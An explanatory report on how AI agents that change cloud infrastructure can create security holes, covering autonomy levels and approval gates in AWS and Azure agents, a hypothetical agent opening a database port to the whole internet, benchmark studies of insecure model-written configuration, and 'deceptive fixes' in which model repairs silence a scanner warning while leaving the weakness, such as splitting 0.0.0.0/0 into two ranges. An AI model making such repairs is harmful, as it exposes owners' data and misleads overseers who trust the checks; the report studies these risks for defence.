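# Security holes created by autonomous infrastructure changes, and how to test and monitor agent-driven operations

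## How automated agents change cloud infrastructure

Cloud infrastructure consists of the servers, networks, databases and permissions that an organisation rents from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure. Engineers change it by sending commands to the provider's interface, for example to create a server or open a port, and the changes take effect soon afterwards. AI agents can now send the same commands. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and calls tools, such as a command line or a cloud interface, to carry out a task. Agents write new configuration, diagnose and repair outages and apply security fixes, in some setups without a person approving each change.

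An agent's change can achieve its purpose and still leave the system less safe. For example, the command an agent uses to repair a broken connection may also open a database to outsiders. The owner sees that the connection works again and has no particular reason to check who can now reach the database.

### Files, permissions and firewall rules

Many organisations describe their infrastructure in text files, a practice called infrastructure as code. A file might declare a database, two application servers and the network that joins them, and a tool then creates what the file declares. Terraform, a widely used tool, works in two steps. The plan step compares the files with Terraform's record of what it built earlier and with what is running, then lists every resource it would create, alter or destroy. The apply step makes the changes. The obvious time to check for mistakes is between the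 two steps, because planning doesn't change the infrastructure.

The files also leave a history of changes, so a team can return to an earlier version. AWS's customer guidance *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* describes a team that updates its infrastructure by hand, gets an unwanted result, and cannot effectively track or revert the changes. Something similar happens when an agent bypasses the files and sends commands directly to the provider. The running system then differs from the declared one, a difference engineers call drift.

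Changes to the files usually go through a delivery pipeline. An author opens a pull request, a proposed edit that colleagues can read and comment on. Automated tests run, a reviewer approves the change, and the pipeline applies it to the live system.

Identity and access permissions are one of the two kinds of settings that matter most for security. They determine which person or program may perform which operation on which resource. AWS groups these permissions into policies and attaches the policies to roles. People and programs, including agents, take on a role when they need its permissions. The usual advice is to follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving each role only the permissions required for its task.

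An AWS security group is a set of firewall rules that control network traffic. Each rule for incoming traffic specifies a protocol, a port and a source. The port is a number that identifies a service on a machine; PostgreSQL, a common database, normally uses 5432. The source is often a range of addresses, such as 10.0.1.0/24, which covers the 256 private addresses from 10.0.1.0 to 10.0.1.255. The range 0.0.0.0/0 covers every address in IPv4, the older and still common internet addressing system. A security group drops incoming connections that match none of its rules.

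A bug in application code normally has to get through a build, tests and a release before it reaches anyone, and an attacker must then find the input that triggers it. An error in these settings, such as an unsafe firewall rule, is live as soon as the provider applies it. No error appears in a log, because the provider is doing exactly what the configuration specifies. Engineers call such a valid but unsafe setting a misconfiguration. An attacker may need only an ordinary database program and the right address to exploit one.

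### The agent's loop

Operations agents follow a routine that human operators worked out long before them. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps: detect a problem, narrow the search to one component, find the underlying cause, apply a fix, and verify that the system is healthy again. The agents work from telemetry, meaning the logs, measurements and request traces that a running system produces. Much of the work concerns settings. One study the paper cites found that roughly 60% of the severe incidents it examined had causes outside the application's code, including configuration, deployment and dependencies between services.

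*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in network and IT operations, describes a typical case in which a service slows down after a routine deployment. The agent should look up recent changes, run a few well-chosen queries and propose a remedy, such as switching off the new feature. Any action that alters the system should then pass policy checks and be applied to a small part of the system first, with conditions that trigger a reversal.

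The condition that tells an agent to stop working matters a good deal for security. Li and colleagues built a research system that runs applications on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. Small programs called detectors monitor the application. When one fires, the system starts an agent, which keeps working until no detector fires. A separate agent writes the first detectors from a human's description of healthy operation, so the repairing agent cannot redefine success to finish early. Across 11 open-source applications, the system's memory of past incidents cut resolution time on recurring faults by 52%, measured as the time until users regained access. But a repair that restored access and also exposed a database would count as a success, unless the human's description of health had covered who can connect.

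### Levels of autonomy

Bilal and colleagues define an agent's level of autonomy by three things: the tools it may use to read, the tools it may use to write, and the gates it cannot bypass, such as policy checks and approvals. They also separate the authority to propose a change from the authority to execute it. Four levels cover most of what is on sale:

1. Read-only diagnosis. The agent investigates and reports, and a person makes any change.
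2. Proposed change. The agent drafts the change, for instance as a pull request, and cannot apply it.
3. Change applied after approval. The agent waits for a person's consent and then acts.
4. Change applied alone. The agent acts and reports afterwards.

AWS DevOps Agent moved from the first two levels to the third within a few months. In June 2026 its tools could open tickets and support cases but could not otherwise change a customer's resources. AWS counted this limit among its protections against prompt injection, in which someone plants text in data that an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. On August 25, according to AWS's *What's new*, the company added "directed actions", which the agent performs when an operator explicitly asks. Read-only actions are available from the start, but customers must enable those that create or modify resources. By December 2 the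 product had become AWS Ops Agent, and AWS's *Document history* listed new pages on mitigation plans that an operator runs one stage at a time and can stop or roll back.

The agent pauses for approval and resumes when the service receives either APPROVED or REJECTED, as AWS's *ApprovalAction* specifies. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, gave the agent a role with AWS's ready-made policy and found that it allows nearly everything except managing identities, credentials and accounts. However, the role sets only the agent's maximum permissions. For each approved operation, the agent receives temporary credentials that cover that operation and the resources it concerns, and AWS keeps a list of eligible operations. Even with approval, the agent does not delete resources, loosen the boundaries on its own permissions, or hand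 a role to another service, which could widen its reach indirectly.

A customer can also route the agent's findings through the delivery pipeline. In a setup AWS published on its developer blog, a coding tool called Kiro CLI takes the agent's mitigation plan, edits the configuration or code, and opens a pull request. The change is deployed once a person approves it, which is the only human step.

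Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running) goes up to the fourth level. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two settings. In Review mode, the agent proposes an infrastructure operation and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, the agent executes the operation immediately and reports what it did. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* adds a ReadOnly mode for agents that only monitor, and says the agent can run anything a person can run in Azure's command-line tool.

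The mode determines only whether the agent asks for approval before acting. Its access to a resource depends on its permissions, and if it lacks the necessary permission, it must request temporary access from a user, even in Autonomous mode. In Review mode, the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for Azure infrastructure operations. The agent can still send emails, post to chat and query outside data sources without this approval step, based on its reasoning and instructions, unless the customer adds separate controls.

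A new Azure agent starts in Review mode, but that setting is a fallback. Each incident response plan and scheduled task has its own mode, which defaults to Autonomous. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, so a production incident plan left on the default goes against that recommendation.

Microsoft advises customers to begin in Review mode, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and switch to Autonomous mode for the patterns they consistently approve. This is reasonable, but consistent approval shows only that the operator and the agent agree. They could both have overlooked the same unsafe setting.

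Commercial pressure favors giving agents more autonomy. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that most businesses still have a person review critical decisions, and that many users feel this defeats the purpose because the agents are constantly waiting for approval. But Bilal and colleagues find that the evidence is comparatively strong for agents that read and diagnose, and much less complete for agents that change configuration or run unattended.

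### An open database port

The same change can be a good repair and a security hole, as in the following hypothetical case. A small online shop runs its application on servers in the range 10.0.1.0/24 and keeps customer records in a PostgreSQL database. The database still has a public internet address from when an outside contractor needed access, so the shop relies on a firewall rule to keep strangers out.

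One evening the shop adds capacity, and its application moves to new servers in the range 10.0.2.0/24. The database's security group has no rule allowing traffic from that range, so connections time out and customers see error pages.

An agent with authority to change firewall rules receives the alarm. It finds the time-outs on port 5432 in the logs, inspects the security group and correctly concludes that the firewall is blocking the application. It then changes the rule's source to 0.0.0.0/0. The application reconnects, the error rate drops to zero, every health check passes, and the agent closes the incident.

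| | Rule before | Rule after the agent's repair | A narrow repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol and port | TCP 5432 | TCP 5432 | TCP 5432 |
| Allowed source | 10.0.1.0/24 | 0.0.0.0/0 | 10.0.2.0/24 |
| Who can connect | Machines in the old application range | Any machine on the internet | Machines in the new application range |
| Does the shop work? | No, after the move | Yes | Yes |

The narrow repair would have taken no longer. The health checks pass with either repair because they test only whether wanted traffic gets through, not whether unwanted connections from outside are blocked.

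A stranger who can connect to the database still needs a password to log in. But strangers can now guess passwords, try ones leaked from other sites, or attack an unpatched flaw in the database software, none of which they could do the day before. If the database had not had a public address, the new rule would have admitted only machines with a private route to it, such as others on the company's network. That hole would be smaller, but it would grow if someone later gave the database a public address.

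The shop's Terraform file still declares the old range, so the next apply would restore the old rule, closing the hole but taking the shop down again. An engineer who sees the outage return might well fix it by copying 0.0.0.0/0 into the file, which would make the hole part of the declared configuration.

At lower levels of autonomy, a person has a chance to prevent the same mistake. If the agent only diagnoses the problem, an engineer picks the source range. If the agent opens a pull request, a reviewer sees the range and has some time to think about it. If the agent requests approval during the incident, the range appears next to an Approve button, and the person deciding is eager to get the shop back online. Approval protects the database only if that person reads the source range and knows what it means.

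In August 2026, Takayama tested a similar case by deleting the incoming rule of a database's security group to break the connection. AWS's agent investigated and proposed adding a rule, but could not carry out the plan. The role's policy allowed the change, but AWS's list of supported operations did not include adding an incoming rule. So at that date AWS's agent could not have opened the shop's port through a directed action. It was able to fix a second fault, a missing network route, by adding the route after Takayama approved the fix, and the application recovered. Microsoft describes no comparable restriction on Azure's agent if its permissions extend to network rules, and an agent that writes Terraform files can put any source range into a pull request.

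### Security holes, outages and data loss

The shop suffered two kinds of harm that evening, and a third was possible. An outage leaves people unable to use a service they depend on. Data loss means data is gone or damaged and the owner cannot fully restore it. A security hole is any unintended access or weakness that an attacker could use, even if no one has used it yet. Wheatley's examples of agents going wrong involve all three: leaked customer data, critical databases taken offline, and deleted databases.

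Customers report an outage within minutes, but lost data may go unnoticed until someone needs it, and how much can be recovered depends on the backups. A security hole can exist for months without causing any symptoms, and an intruder who has already copied records will still have them after it is closed.

One harm can also lead to another. The agent ended the shop's outage by creating a security hole. A clumsy attempt to close the hole would bring the outage back, and an intruder who got in could delete the records. Safeguards against one harm may do little against the others. AWS's agent refuses to delete resources, even with approval, which guards against data loss. That refusal would not have blocked the command that exposed the shop's database, because the command didn't delete anything.

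## Insecure settings in configuration written by language models

Agents write a fast-growing share of infrastructure code. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure files on GitHub. Agents contributed to fewer than 100 a month before May 2025, but to 8,057 in May 2026, about 23% of that month's total. Most of these came from ordinary developer accounts and could be identified as agent work only from traces in the commit records.

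Engineers write plenty of unsafe configuration too, so a count of flaws in a model's output means little without the same count for people.

### A comparison with human-written templates

Shaw (2026) made that comparison in *Compared to What?* with a benchmark called GenIaC-SecBench. Its 100 deployment tasks are written in plain English. Sixty are simple and involve a single service, and 40 are complex and combine networks, identities and databases. Shaw gave each task to 12 model configurations, which covered nine models from six companies, with two of the models run in more than one reasoning mode. Each configuration got one request per task, with no tools and no chance to revise. The standing instructions asked for production-ready code from a "senior cloud infrastructure engineer" and did not mention security. The 1,200 attempts produced 1,196 usable files.

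Shaw then ran three scanners from different companies, Checkov, Trivy and KICS, over every file. These programs test configuration against a list of security rules and report each broken rule as a finding. They produced 38,803 findings in all. Shaw also ran them, with the same settings, over 634 human-written templates from three public repositories.

Longer files give scanners more to flag, so Shaw's main measure is vulnerability density, which is the number of findings from all three scanners divided by the number of resources the file declares, such as storage buckets, servers or networks. A file with four resources and ten findings has a density of 2.5. If all three scanners flag the same open port, that counts as three findings.

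Dividing findings by the number of resources does not remove the effect of file size. Human templates with one resource had 4.51 findings per resource, while those with twenty or more had 1.10. That difference, about fourfold, is larger than Shaw's overall gap between models and people. One likely reason is that large files contain many items that scanners rarely flag, such as network routes. Another is that some protections in Terraform are themselves resources. For example, a block on public access to a bucket removes a finding and also adds one to the resource count.

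If files aren't matched for size, the same model can look more or less secure than people. The median human template had a density of 1.00, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a median of 4.00 on the simple tasks and 0.68 on the complex ones. It looks better on the complex tasks simply because its files there were much longer than most human templates. Shaw therefore compared model files only with human files of similar size.

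| Resources in the file | Model density as a multiple of human density |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 to 5 | 2.3 |
| 6 to 10 | 1.8 |
| 11 to 20 | 2.3 |
| 20 or more | 1.4 (not statistically significant) |

Weighted across these groups, all 12 configurations had between 3.21 and 3.87 times the human density, and the pooled figure was 3.50. The range is narrow for a set that includes both small open models and GPT-5. Shaw suspects the training data is the cause, since public repositories contain many permissive examples, and concludes that switching to another company's model would not help much. Shaw adds that the gap is widest for short snippets, which reviewers are least likely to read closely.

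### Problems with the threefold figure

The overall average ratio of 3.5 must come largely from single-resource files, because no group of files with more than one resource has a ratio above 2.4.

Shaw's resource counter worked best on Terraform. In the models' files for CloudFormation, AWS's own format, it found an average of 0.90 resources per file, although a working template needs at least one. Shaw therefore warns against comparing densities across formats. Undercounting may also have put some larger files in the one-resource group with all their findings, which would inflate the 4.9. A ratio of about two, as in the middle groups, is probably a safer estimate.

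Many of the tasks also asked for something unsafe. One called for a server with a public address and an open port for SSH, a protocol for remote login. A model that writes this file has followed its instructions, so the resulting finding doesn't show what the model does by default. By Shaw's count, 52 of the 100 prompts asked for an insecure state, 33 asked for a protective one, and 15 described only what the system should do. The paper's first version had described all 100 as functional. Lokesh Chauhan, a researcher with no earlier connection to the work, found the error in the released files, and Shaw corrected it.

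Chauhan had sorted the prompts under slightly different rules, and Shaw reports the size-matched ratios both ways.

| What the prompt asked for | Ratio, Shaw's sorting | Ratio, Chauhan's sorting |
|---|---|---|
| An insecure setting | 3.72 | 3.73 |
| A protective setting | 2.39 | 3.38 |
| Function only | 4.01 | 2.50 |
| All prompts | 3.50 | 3.50 |

When prompts that request insecure settings are excluded, all 12 model configurations still have a higher density of insecure settings than human-written files. The ratio ranges from 2.40 to 3.87 under Shaw's sorting of the prompts and from 2.48 to 4.21 under Chauhan's. The benchmark cannot establish how models behave when nobody mentions security. Only the function-only prompts test this, and the estimated ratio is 4.01 under one sorting and 2.50 under the other. These estimates rest on 149 files in one case and 103 in the other, spread over the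 12 configurations.

The human-written templates are also an imperfect baseline. They were not written for these tasks, and many are curated examples, which may be simpler or tidier than what companies run.

Each finding in these figures means that a setting breaks a rule, not necessarily that it creates a security hole. Some rules have little to do with attackers. For example, the released data, *GenIaC SecBench*, include a Checkov finding for a storage bucket with no time limit on failed uploads, which may waste some money but does not let an attacker in. Trivy and KICS grade their findings by severity, and 18% were high or critical, while half were low or informational. Checkov does not grade findings without a paid subscription. Shaw did not test whether an attacker could exploit any of the findings.

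Most of the files would not have deployed as written. Only 27% to 35% of those from the leading models passed a check against the cloud provider's required format. An agent would normally read the error message and try again, but Shaw's single-request design did not allow that.

### When scanners disagree

In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) used a stricter measure, the share of files that pass a scanner outright. They gave seven models 17 AWS tasks involving storage buckets, encryption keys and private networks. Each task had six prompt versions, and each model attempted every version five times. They ran the scanners only on files that Terraform accepted as valid.

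Validity was a poor indicator of security. Terraform accepted 77.8% of the files from WizardCoder-33B, a small open model, but none of them passed Checkov.

The model that the paper calls Claude Opus 4 had the best security results, although the listed identifier belongs to Claude Opus 4.5. With the most detailed security instructions, 92.5% of its valid files passed Trivy and 23.1% passed Checkov. Of the 134 valid files, 31 passed both, 93 passed only Trivy, and 10 failed both. No file from any model passed Checkov but failed Trivy.

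Both scanners read the same files, so the difference comes from their rules and the threshold for passing. Vargas and colleagues ignored Trivy's low-severity findings but failed a file if it broke a single Checkov rule. Across all the models, files most often broke the Checkov rules requiring event notifications for storage buckets (583 failures) and a copy of each bucket in another region (534). A bucket without notifications is no easier to break into, and the copy protects against data loss and outages. Files also often lacked network traffic logs (229 failures), which help an investigator trace an intruder but do not keep one out.

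So the 23.1% does not mean that the other three-quarters of the files had security holes. The 92.5% does not prove safety either, because Trivy can only find what its rules describe. A general rule can forbid opening a database to the whole internet, which the agent did in the online shop example, but it can't specify that 10.0.2.0/24 is the right range for that shop.

Scanners differ on other platforms too. *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (2026) lists more than 110 checks for Checkov, 140 for KICS and 160 for Trivy, and the three tools use different severity scales. A pass rate therefore means little without the name of the scanner and the severity threshold. A team that uses a scanner as a release gate also has to decide which rules should block a change.

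### Security instructions

Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026), in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, tested models with requests that steer them towards unsafe settings. They based 89 scenarios on unsafe patterns in real files for Ansible and Puppet, two tools that configure software on servers. A scenario might ask for passwords protected with SHA1, an outdated algorithm. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each produced a secure script in 7% of cases. When the request explicitly asked for "secure" code, the rate rose to 17% for GPT-4o and 8% for Gemini, although the paper elsewhere gives 19% as the upper limit.

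Asking the models for security produced more warnings than safe scripts. The share of scripts that were insecure and came with no warning fell from 75% to 44% for GPT-4o and from 56% to 34% for Gemini. A warning helps only if someone reads it before the script is used, and an agent may apply a script without anyone reading the reply.

Firouzi and colleagues designed every scenario to draw out a flaw, so the 7% is not a rate for ordinary requests. Their list of flaws also includes comments such as "TODO", which attackers might use as a clue but which don't give access by themselves.

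More specific instructions work better, at least with strong models. Vargas and colleagues tried three levels: no security instructions, general advice on topics like encryption and public access, and a list of the exact scanner rules. The number of Claude Opus 4.5 files that passed Trivy rose from 4 to 105 to 124, and the number that passed Checkov rose from 0 to 4 to 31. GPT-5.4's Trivy passes rose from 2 to 51, then fell to 24. The detailed rules led it to write more elaborate combinations of encryption keys and logs, with dependencies that Trivy could not resolve. The small open models hardly improved at any level.

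In *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026) put an entire security checklist into the prompt. They first asked 16 models for an Ansible role (a reusable set of setup instructions) for the Tomcat web server, without giving any security guidance. All 16 roles had security flaws, and none used Ansible's encrypted store for passwords. Fifteen scored slightly below the average for a collection of mostly community-written roles, typically about 0.61 against 0.634 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gap looks far smaller than Shaw's threefold one, although the scales differ.

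The team then added rules from the CIS benchmarks, widely used lists of secure settings from the Center for Internet Security. Only four of the 16 models produced correct code that met the team's requirements. In tests on running servers, Claude Opus 4 did best, satisfying 20 of the 21 rules for Tomcat and all seven for the MongoDB database. The best community roles satisfied five and three. The comparison favored the models, because their prompt contained the rules being tested, while the community authors were not writing to that checklist. The result does show that a capable model can follow a long list of precise security rules.

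Gemini 2.5 Pro counted as one of the four successes but met only 38.1% of the Tomcat rules. General coding skill was evidently not enough to succeed, since Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score of the 16 models on SWE-bench, a coding test, yet failed with incomplete code and syntax errors.

### Reasoning, feedback and training

Extra reasoning seems to help a little. Shaw tested Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's extended thinking, in which the model works through a problem before it answers. Density on the simple tasks fell by 13.2%, which would reduce a 3.5-fold gap to about threefold, but the drop was not statistically significant after Shaw corrected for comparing all 66 pairs of configurations. Telling the model to think step by step had no measurable effect. The model also did little extended thinking. On a typical simple task it used 29 tokens (fragments of words) for reasoning and 886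 for the whole answer, so the effect of longer reasoning remains unknown.

An agent can also run a scanner and correct its own file. When Vargas and colleagues tested one round of this, GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 17.7% to 61.4% on Trivy, but only from 0.5% to 2.8% on Checkov. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 8.5% to 20.8% on Checkov. Trivy's findings tend to identify a specific resource to change, while many Checkov rules require new components, such as a log or an encryption key. The before and after figures cover different sets of files, since the later set excludes files that had already passed both scanners. For WizardCoder-33B, the number of valid files also fell from 397 before the revision to 171 after it. The pass rates don't show whether a revision removed the weakness or only the warning.

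Feedback from trial deployments can improve configuration without necessarily making it secure. Khan, Wasif and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code*, divided the work among eight specialised agents and gave them results from validation tools and trial deployments. GPT-5's score on a benchmark called IaC-Eval rose from 54.90 to 74.02, and most of the gain disappeared when the team removed the deployment feedback. IaC-Eval measures whether the configuration is correct for the task, not whether it is secure. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, also used repeated feedback to get templates to deploy. Deployment improved across their 153 scenarios, but only 8.4% of the templates passed the security check.

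Training on security examples can make a model much better at recognising flaws. In *GENSIAC*, Li, Grella and colleagues (2025) built 22,000 examples and used them to train CodeLlama, an open coding model from Meta. The F1 score combines the share of real flaws a model reports with the share of its reports that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. CodeLlama's score rose from 0.276 to 0.771 when it wrote code and from 0.303 to 0.858 when it inspected existing code. GPT-4 without this training scored 0.549 and 0.592 respectively.

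But the training teaches the model to label a flaw, not to remove it. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model writes a script that creates a user with the password "secret" and includes a comment advising the reader to remove hard-coded secrets. An engineer might take the advice, but an agent that runs the script unchanged creates the user with that password.

### Newer models and real repositories

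All of these experiments used models that are no longer the latest.

| Experiment | Main models tested |
|---|---|
| Shaw | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash, Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-3 |
| Vargas and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, four small open models |
| Konala and colleagues | 16 models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 |
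| Firouzi and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Li, Grella and colleagues | CodeLlama, with GPT-4 and others for comparison |

Newer models are already available, including the one on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, but it is hard to predict how they would score. In Shaw's results, stronger models had no clear advantage over weaker ones, which suggests that greater general ability may not close the gap. But the models that did best with detailed rules were those that could follow many instructions at once, and newer models may well be better at that.

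Evidence from real projects is more limited. Barrak and colleagues estimated that 14.2% of agent-written pull requests from ordinary accounts broadened permissions, compared with 9.8% of human-written ones. After allowing for labelling errors, they could not rule out that the difference was due to chance. Broader permissions are also not necessarily a security hole, since a new service may need the access.

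They also paired agent and human pull requests from the same repository and period, a matched control that Shaw's benchmark lacks. Agents and people introduced wasteful or poorly organised settings, such as oversized servers, at almost the same rate (10.4% and 10.3%), but the comparison did not cover security. The median agent pull request from an ordinary account changed 302 lines, compared with 71 for a human one, so a reviewer has about four times as much text to check for an unsafe address range.

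## Automated repairs that leave or create a security hole

Scanner feedback raised pass rates in experiments by Vargas and colleagues. However, a repair that passes may have removed the warning without fixing the weakness, or may have fixed one weakness and added another.

### The repair loop

Most automated repair follows the same routine. A scanner reports a finding, with the name of the broken rule and the lines that break it. A language model receives the file and the finding and returns an edited file. The scanner then runs again, and the model keeps revising the file using the new scanner output until the finding is gone or the loop reaches a set limit.

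Suppose the online shop's engineer copied 0.0.0.0/0 into the Terraform file and the scanner has a rule against that exact text on database ports. Several edits would satisfy the rule.

| Edit to the allowed source | Finding gone? | Shop works? | Who can connect to the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with 10.0.2.0/24 | Yes | Yes | The application servers |
| Replace it with 0.0.0.0/1 and 128.0.0.0/1 | Yes | Yes | Any machine on the internet |
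| Delete the firewall rule | Yes | No | Nobody |

The two ranges in the middle row each cover half of all IPv4 addresses, so together they admit everyone. A repair like this, which removes the scanner's warning but leaves the weakness in place, is a deceptive fix. The term describes the result, not what the model intended.

The model usually returns the whole file, so an edit that sets the right address range might also drop the line that encrypts the database's disk. That would be a security regression, which means that a security check that passed before a change fails after it.

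Fairly recent models often fail the scanner's test on the first attempt. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick on 50 flawed Terraform files from Checkov's test suite. A repair counted as verified if the file still parsed, passed the target rule and failed no new rules. With one attempt, 32% to 50% of repairs were verified, depending on the model and the prompt. With scanner feedback and up to two retries, Opus reached 92%, Maverick 70% and Sonnet 68%. Kubernetes files were easier, and both Claude models repaired all 20 on the first attempt.

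In one case, a scanner flagged an unencrypted disk. Sonnet switched off the server's public internet address, which looks like a security improvement but leaves the disk unencrypted. The scanner flagged the disk again, and Sonnet added encryption on its second attempt. A reviewer who saw only the first edit might well have accepted it.

The single-attempt figures probably understate the models' ability. One of the two prompts did not name the broken rule, so the model had to guess which flaw to fix. The other named the rule and the resource, but Chauhan graded the whole file. These test files often contain several deliberately flawed resources, so a model could repair the named resource and still fail.

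The 92% may be too high, because Checkov supplied the feedback and also graded the repairs, so a deceptive fix would count as verified. The test for new failures also compared only lists of rule names. If one disk in a file already failed the encryption rule, the test would miss a repair that removed encryption from a second disk, because the rule's name was already on the list.

### TerraProbe's five layers

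*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, June 2026) looked directly for deceptive fixes. It collected 288 repairs, 96 each from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the 96 Terraform modules, 68 came from public GitHub projects and 28 contained a single defect that the researchers had planted. For each repair, the model received the file, one Checkov finding, and an instruction to produce a minimal patch for that finding only. It had one attempt and no feedback.

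Every repair went through five layers of checks. These are the results for Gemini, the primary model.

| Layer | Test | Repairs that passed, of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The targeted finding is gone | 80 (83.3%) |
| 2 | The file passes every Checkov rule | 10 (10.4%) |
| 3 | Terraform accepts the file as valid | 87 (90.6%) |
| 4 | Terraform produces a plan | 38 (39.6%) |
| 5 | The new plan is comparable with the plan from before the repair | 37 (38.5%) |

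The fall from 83.3% to 10.4% is less alarming than it looks, because the prompt told the model to leave unrelated resources alone, and so even a perfect repair would fail layer 2 if the file had other, older findings. However, 10 of the 23 planted-defect repairs that human judges accepted as genuine introduced at least one new finding.

Layer 4 results depend on the test environment as much as on the repair. Terraform could not produce a plan for many of the GitHub modules even before the model changed them, because it could not load their dependencies in the isolated test environment. When the researchers supplied extra scaffolding, the number of GitHub modules that reached layer 5 rose from 14 to 45.

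A deceptive fix can pass the automated layers, so people examined the repairs that reached layer 5. All 23 planted-defect repairs were genuine. Of the 14 GitHub repairs, 10 were deceptive (the paper's 71.4%), three were genuine and one had not removed the finding. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 88%.

The judges also examined 31 GitHub repairs that ran with the scaffolding and found no deceptive fixes. Alsaid and colleagues treat these repairs as a side test and leave them out of the headline rate. Together with the other 14, they make up the 45 modules that reached layer 5, so the pooled rate would be 10 in 45, or 22%.

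GPT-4o produced nine deceptive fixes in 14 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced eight. Alsaid and colleagues conclude that the problem is systemic and not specific to one model, but 14 cases per model are too few to establish that the rates are alike. Some of their figures also can't be right. They report that 80.0% of GPT-4o's nine deceptive fixes and 85.7% of Claude's eight introduced a new finding, but no whole number of cases gives either percentage.

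### A surviving wildcard and a mislabelled rule

Nine of Gemini's ten deceptive fixes involve the Checkov rule CKV2_AWS_11, and according to the paper, all nine leave a wildcard permission in place. An AWS permission policy is a list of statements, each naming actions and the resources they apply to. An asterisk is a wildcard that stands for all actions or all resources. AWS considers the statements together, so a request can go through if one allows it and none forbids it.

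In one case, the original policy allowed every action in S3, AWS's storage service, on every resource. The model split the statement in two.

| | Actions allowed | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| Before, the only statement | All S3 actions | All |
| After, first statement | Logged actions | A specific named resource |
| After, second statement | All S3 actions | All |

The first new statement looks careful but has no effect, because the second already allows everything. According to the paper, Checkov no longer reported the finding. Anyone with the policy would still have the same access to stored files, including the ability to delete them.

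In another of the nine cases, the original policy allowed every identity-management action, and the model narrowed this to read-only actions, still on all resources. Alsaid and colleagues describe the permissions in every case as unchanged or worse, but this change was a partial repair, because someone who could previously create an administrator could now only look one up.

A bigger problem with these nine cases is that Alsaid and colleagues describe CKV2_AWS_11 as a rule against wildcard resources in permission policies, but Checkov's own index lists it as "Ensure VPC flow logging is enabled in all VPCs". A VPC is a private network inside AWS, and flow logs record its traffic. *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code*, from Palo Alto Networks, which maintains Checkov, classifies a similarly numbered rule as a low-severity logging issue.

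The researchers may have recorded the wrong rule number for cases that actually concern a rule about permissions. If so, the findings would still hold once the label was corrected. But if the number is right, the prompt asked the models to turn on traffic logging and leave unrelated resources alone, so a model that left an old wildcard in place followed the instructions.

Alternatively, the repairs may have created the wildcards. Switching on flow logs usually means adding a role that can write them, and a carelessly written policy for that role would contain a wildcard. This would explain why nine of the ten deceptive fixes introduced a new finding, but it contradicts the paper's description of the original files.

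The 71.4% figure can't be used as a rate until someone checks the nine files. Even without it, the two address ranges that each cover half the internet show that deceptive fixes are possible. How common they are in practice is unknown.

### Repairs that break a passing check

*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, August 2026) provides better evidence on security regressions. It analysed runs in which Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote Terraform files for 458 tasks and then revised them for up to five rounds. After each round, the models received error messages from Terraform and Checkov. The study covered 5,968 timelines, each tracking one task under one setup. Earlier studies had reported the best result so far, which can never fall and so hides any round that made a file worse.

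Agyekum and Santos followed 30 Checkov rules from each version to the next. At least one regression occurred in 13.8% of timelines under an inclusive count and in 3.3% under a strict one. The two differ because one rule can apply to several resources in the same file. The inclusive count includes a regression if a rule passed for at least one resource before the repair and failed for at least one after it. The strict count includes it only if the rule passed for every resource before and failed for every resource after.

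Take a file with two storage buckets, A and B, and a rule that requires encryption.

| Encrypted before | Encrypted after | What happened | Inclusive count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Neither | Both lost encryption | Regression | Regression |
| A and B | A | B lost encryption | Regression | None |
| A | Neither | A lost encryption | Regression | None |
| A | A | Nothing changed | Regression | None |

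The strict count misses two of the three real losses. The inclusive count finds all three but also wrongly flags the unchanged file.

Agyekum and Santos call about three-quarters of the inclusive cases measurement artifacts. This is too lenient on the models, because those cases can include files in which a bucket really did lose its encryption. They acknowledge this elsewhere and advise operators to act on the inclusive count. Comparing each bucket with its earlier state would show how many regressions are real, but they recorded only rule names.

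Both counts miss any weakness outside the 30 rules. They also compare scanner results only between consecutive versions, so they miss a check that passes, has no result in the next round because the file is invalid, and then fails. They may miss many regressions this way. In 28.5% of timelines, some check switched back and forth between pass and fail, which requires at least one change from pass to fail, but only 13.8% of timelines have a recorded regression.

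The rate per repair step is more useful to someone deciding whether to run another round. The 5,968 timelines contained only 4,440 steps with scanner results from both before and after the repair, so many timelines had no step in which a regression could be detected. Of those 4,440 steps, 24.8% contained a regression under the inclusive count and 5.2% under the strict one.

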